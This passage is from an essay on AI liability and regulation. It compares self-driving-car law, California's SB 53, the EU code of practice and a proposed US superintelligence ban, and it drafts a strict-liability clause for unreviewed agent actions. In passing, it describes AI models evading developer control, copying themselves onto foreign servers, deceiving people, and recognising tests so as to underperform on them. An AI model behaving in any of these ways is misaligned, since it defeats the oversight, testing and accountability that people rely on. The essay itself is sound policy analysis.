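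Under the Act, responsibility for how the car drives can return to the person in it only after a warning. A car that relies on being able to hand over control must issue a demand she can perceive, give her enough time to prepare, and keep driving safely in the meantime. When the time runs out, it must alert her again, and it must cope safely if she still does not respond. She is responsible for how the car drives from the end of that period, unless an offence happens because the car failed to cope safely when she did not respond. This protects her from being blamed for something she had no time to prevent, which is a real danger for anyone who supervises a fast AI agent.

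The Act also avoids the question of what a car intends. A car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence by a human driver even if nobody could prove anything about the driver's state of mind. Running a red light counts, because it is an offence whatever the driver was thinking. The Rhode Island bill on AI instead presumes that the system had a human's state of mind.

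Using a driverless vehicle without an authorised feature and a licensed operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Using the road equivalent of an orphan AI is therefore illegal even if it harms nobody. Once ministers have made the necessary regulations, officers will also be able to seize such a vehicle to find out who is responsible for it. They could not seize an AI agent this way if it had copied itself to rented servers in several countries.

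These provisions deal with offences and regulation. An injured pedestrian would seek compensation mainly under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer of a car that was driving itself to pay without proof that anyone was careless. When the UK Parliament (2024) passed the newer Act, it left ministers to decide when the driver's immunity would take effect.

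### What "loss of control" means in California and Brussels

General-purpose AI is much harder to supervise than driving, which is a single activity that happens on roads the police already patrol, in vehicles that already carry number plates. The first laws about the most advanced models, known as frontier models, mostly require developers to assess and report risks.

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Developers must report any "critical safety incident". A California State Assembly analysis lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one such incident.

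The statute's definition of catastrophic risk comes closer to addressing autonomy. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so, for example, by evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. That requirement is useful after the break-ins of 2026, which involved models that companies were testing internally. But SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, according to a California State Senate press release issued while the bill was still under discussion.

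The loss-of-control heading in SB 53, California's AI safety law, applies only after somebody is hurt, and then requires a report. The July intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have counted under that heading, though another might have applied. In *What is California's AI safety law*, Brookings presents the statute as a way to build the evidence for future regulation. That is a sensible use of a reporting duty, but SB 53 sets no deadline for deciding who pays for harm.

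The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require an injury. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

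For each of these risks, a developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each level and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. It may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If not, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model until the risk is acceptable.

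This is a scale of trigger clauses, written by the companies it binds. The levels can change as fast as the technology, without a new law. But a developer can also set lenient levels, and the main check is that it must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. The code also lists "lawlessness", meaning disregard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have, among the tendencies that could make a model dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues want those duties to bind AI agents, whereas the code treats lawlessness as one factor in a risk assessment.

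### A trigger that may already have fired

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence in the United States. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covered AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the text unveiled later that month as covering AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. If that description is exact, the later text no longer covered systems merely because they match human performance.

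The bill bans superintelligence and also any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It includes precursors because officials might be unable to enforce a ban against a finished superintelligence. A system is banned if it has any one of six listed traits, which include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. People who violate the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

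In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the list covers models people already use. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about what "greatly" accelerating research means. Earlier in November, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in a previous period, mostly because of AI's help with research. But the word "automate" has no such qualification. The criminal penalties apply to both reckless and deliberate violations.

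The criticism of the wording is sound, because the ability to deceive humans is not confined to frontier systems. A modest chatbot can tell a convincing lie, and arguably so can a program that bluffs at poker. The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop current frontier development, since the bill also pauses it until a new federal department has written safety rules. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. But unless judges read that trait narrowly, the bill would ban far more than the sponsors say they want to ban.

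A trigger clause is supposed to distinguish a later situation from the present, but this clause may not. The sponsors could improve it by stating how much of the research process a system has to automate, which test shows this, and who runs the test. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban goes too far.

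Senator Josh Hawley introduced an earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), that would have the government do the testing first. The Secretary of Energy would set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. The program would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A prohibition based on that description would still need to define "long periods."

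### How to measure autonomy

A legislator who sets an autonomy threshold has to decide what to measure. It could be what a model can do alone or how much people actually leave it to do. The European Commission's code treats the ability to operate autonomously as a capability of the model, and the degree of human oversight as part of the setting. One customer might let a model run all weekend while another uses the same model to draft e-mails that a clerk approves.

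A rule about whether a developer may train or release a model has to be based on the model's capability, because it must apply before anyone uses the model. Testers can measure this by giving the model longer and longer tasks and seeing which ones it finishes without help. The result depends partly on the tools and computing power they give it, which developers are supposed to take into account under the code. It also depends on which tasks they choose. An official who authorises a self-driving car can list the roads and weather it may drive in, but nobody can list everything that customers will ask a general-purpose agent to do.

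The computing power used in training can be measured precisely and much more easily than autonomy, but it doesn't show how independently a model can act. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties for such models. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and suggested considering thresholds based on capabilities.

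For a liability rule, the better measure of autonomy is how the system is used. The teacher's disk was wiped because nobody was reviewing the agent, and a court can establish from logs and witnesses whether somebody was. The Automated Vehicles Act also relies on facts of this kind, such as whether a feature was on and whether a person was in a position to take over.

### Staying below the line

Developers could train a model to do badly on the official test, or not try very hard to bring out what it can do. The model might also recognise the test and underperform, which the code classes as a form of deception.

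Lawmakers can respond by using independent testers, keeping the tests secret and setting the threshold below the level that worries them. The code requires developers to give a suitable number of outside evaluators access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one. None of these measures would reliably catch a model that hides an ability even from its developer.

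A developer that keeps a model below a threshold isn't always evading the rule. If it removes the model's ability to break into computers, it has done what the legislature wanted. The threshold fails only when a model scores lower on the test without losing the ability.

Companies can evade a measure of autonomy based on how a system is used more cheaply, by paying someone to click "approve" all day. The rules on handing over control of a car suggest a remedy, which is to count a person's oversight only if she had time to exercise it.

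### Who bears the cost of a late trigger

A trigger can also come too late, and who loses out depends on what the law allows in the meantime. Driverless cars without authorisation are illegal in Britain, so if ministers are slow, companies have to wait, and so do passengers who might have been safer in those cars. When a trigger imposes a duty instead of giving permission, people harmed before it takes effect go without its protection.

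This is a reason to prohibit a technology until it meets the condition, but only where people can manage without it for a while. Businesses already use AI agents for a great deal of harmless work, and a general prohibition would stop most of it. The code takes a middle course by requiring developers to act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. That requirement depends on forecasts about AI, which have often been wrong.

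A liability rule can avoid the timing problem almost entirely, because a court can check after each accident whether the condition was met, and nobody has to notice in advance that the technology meets it. This also eases the Collingridge dilemma, since a legislature can pass the rule early and it will impose little burden until the situation it describes becomes common.

### A sample clause and two hard cases

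A legislature could write such a rule as follows:

1. This section applies when an AI system selects a series of actions towards a goal, one of those actions harms someone, and no individual effectively reviewed that action.
2. An individual effectively reviews an action by approving it beforehand, or by monitoring the system while able to stop it. In either case the individual must have enough time and information to judge the action, and the authority to refuse it.
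3. Whoever deployed the system must compensate the victim for the harm, including financial loss, whether or not anyone was careless.
4. The deployer must prove that this section does not apply.

The travel company would owe the teacher the €4,000 if its agent wiped her disk over a weekend when nobody was watching, or while a supervisor was watching but had only a few seconds to react. If an employee read the request to erase a stranger's computer and approved it, the clause would not apply, but the teacher would have a good claim in negligence. If the company had closed, she would still need an insurer or a compensation fund to pay her.

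The clause would apply to some agents from the first day and to more as businesses stopped reviewing the agents' work. A company could avoid strict liability by reviewing its agents properly. If agents became safer than their reviewers, the company could drop the reviews and buy insurance instead.

An online shop might use an agent that proposes refunds and proposes sending unpaid bills to debt collectors. One employee approves 400 of these actions an hour, or one every nine seconds. That may be enough time to compare a €20 refund with the order, but not to read a customer's correspondence and see that she has already paid. The clause would therefore apply to the bill and probably not to the refund, even though the same agent proposed both and the same person approved them. This seems right, and it gives the shop a reason to slow down for the actions that can do the most damage. But courts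 would have to decide how much time is enough for each kind of action, and companies would have to guess until a fair number of cases had been decided. A regulator could help by publishing minimum review times for common tasks.

An e-mail security program is harder to classify. It wrongly classes a bakery's messages as fraudulent, blocks them and reports the bakery to a shared blacklist. Other companies stop receiving the bakery's e-mails, and it loses a week of orders. If programmers wrote a fixed rule to block every message classed as fraudulent and report its sender, the program made only one choice, so it did not select a series of actions. If the program itself decided that a report would be useful, it did select a series of actions, and the clause applies. The bakery loses the same orders either way and cannot see how the program works. Subsection 4 helps by requiring the company that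 deployed the program to prove that the rule was fixed, but the bakery would still go uncompensated if the company succeeded.

The legislature could cover both versions by deleting the words "a series of actions", but every company that runs a spam filter would then be strictly liable for every message the filter wrongly blocks. If the legislature keeps the words, some victims will lose their strict liability claims because of a design choice they could not have known about, and will have to rely on negligence law.
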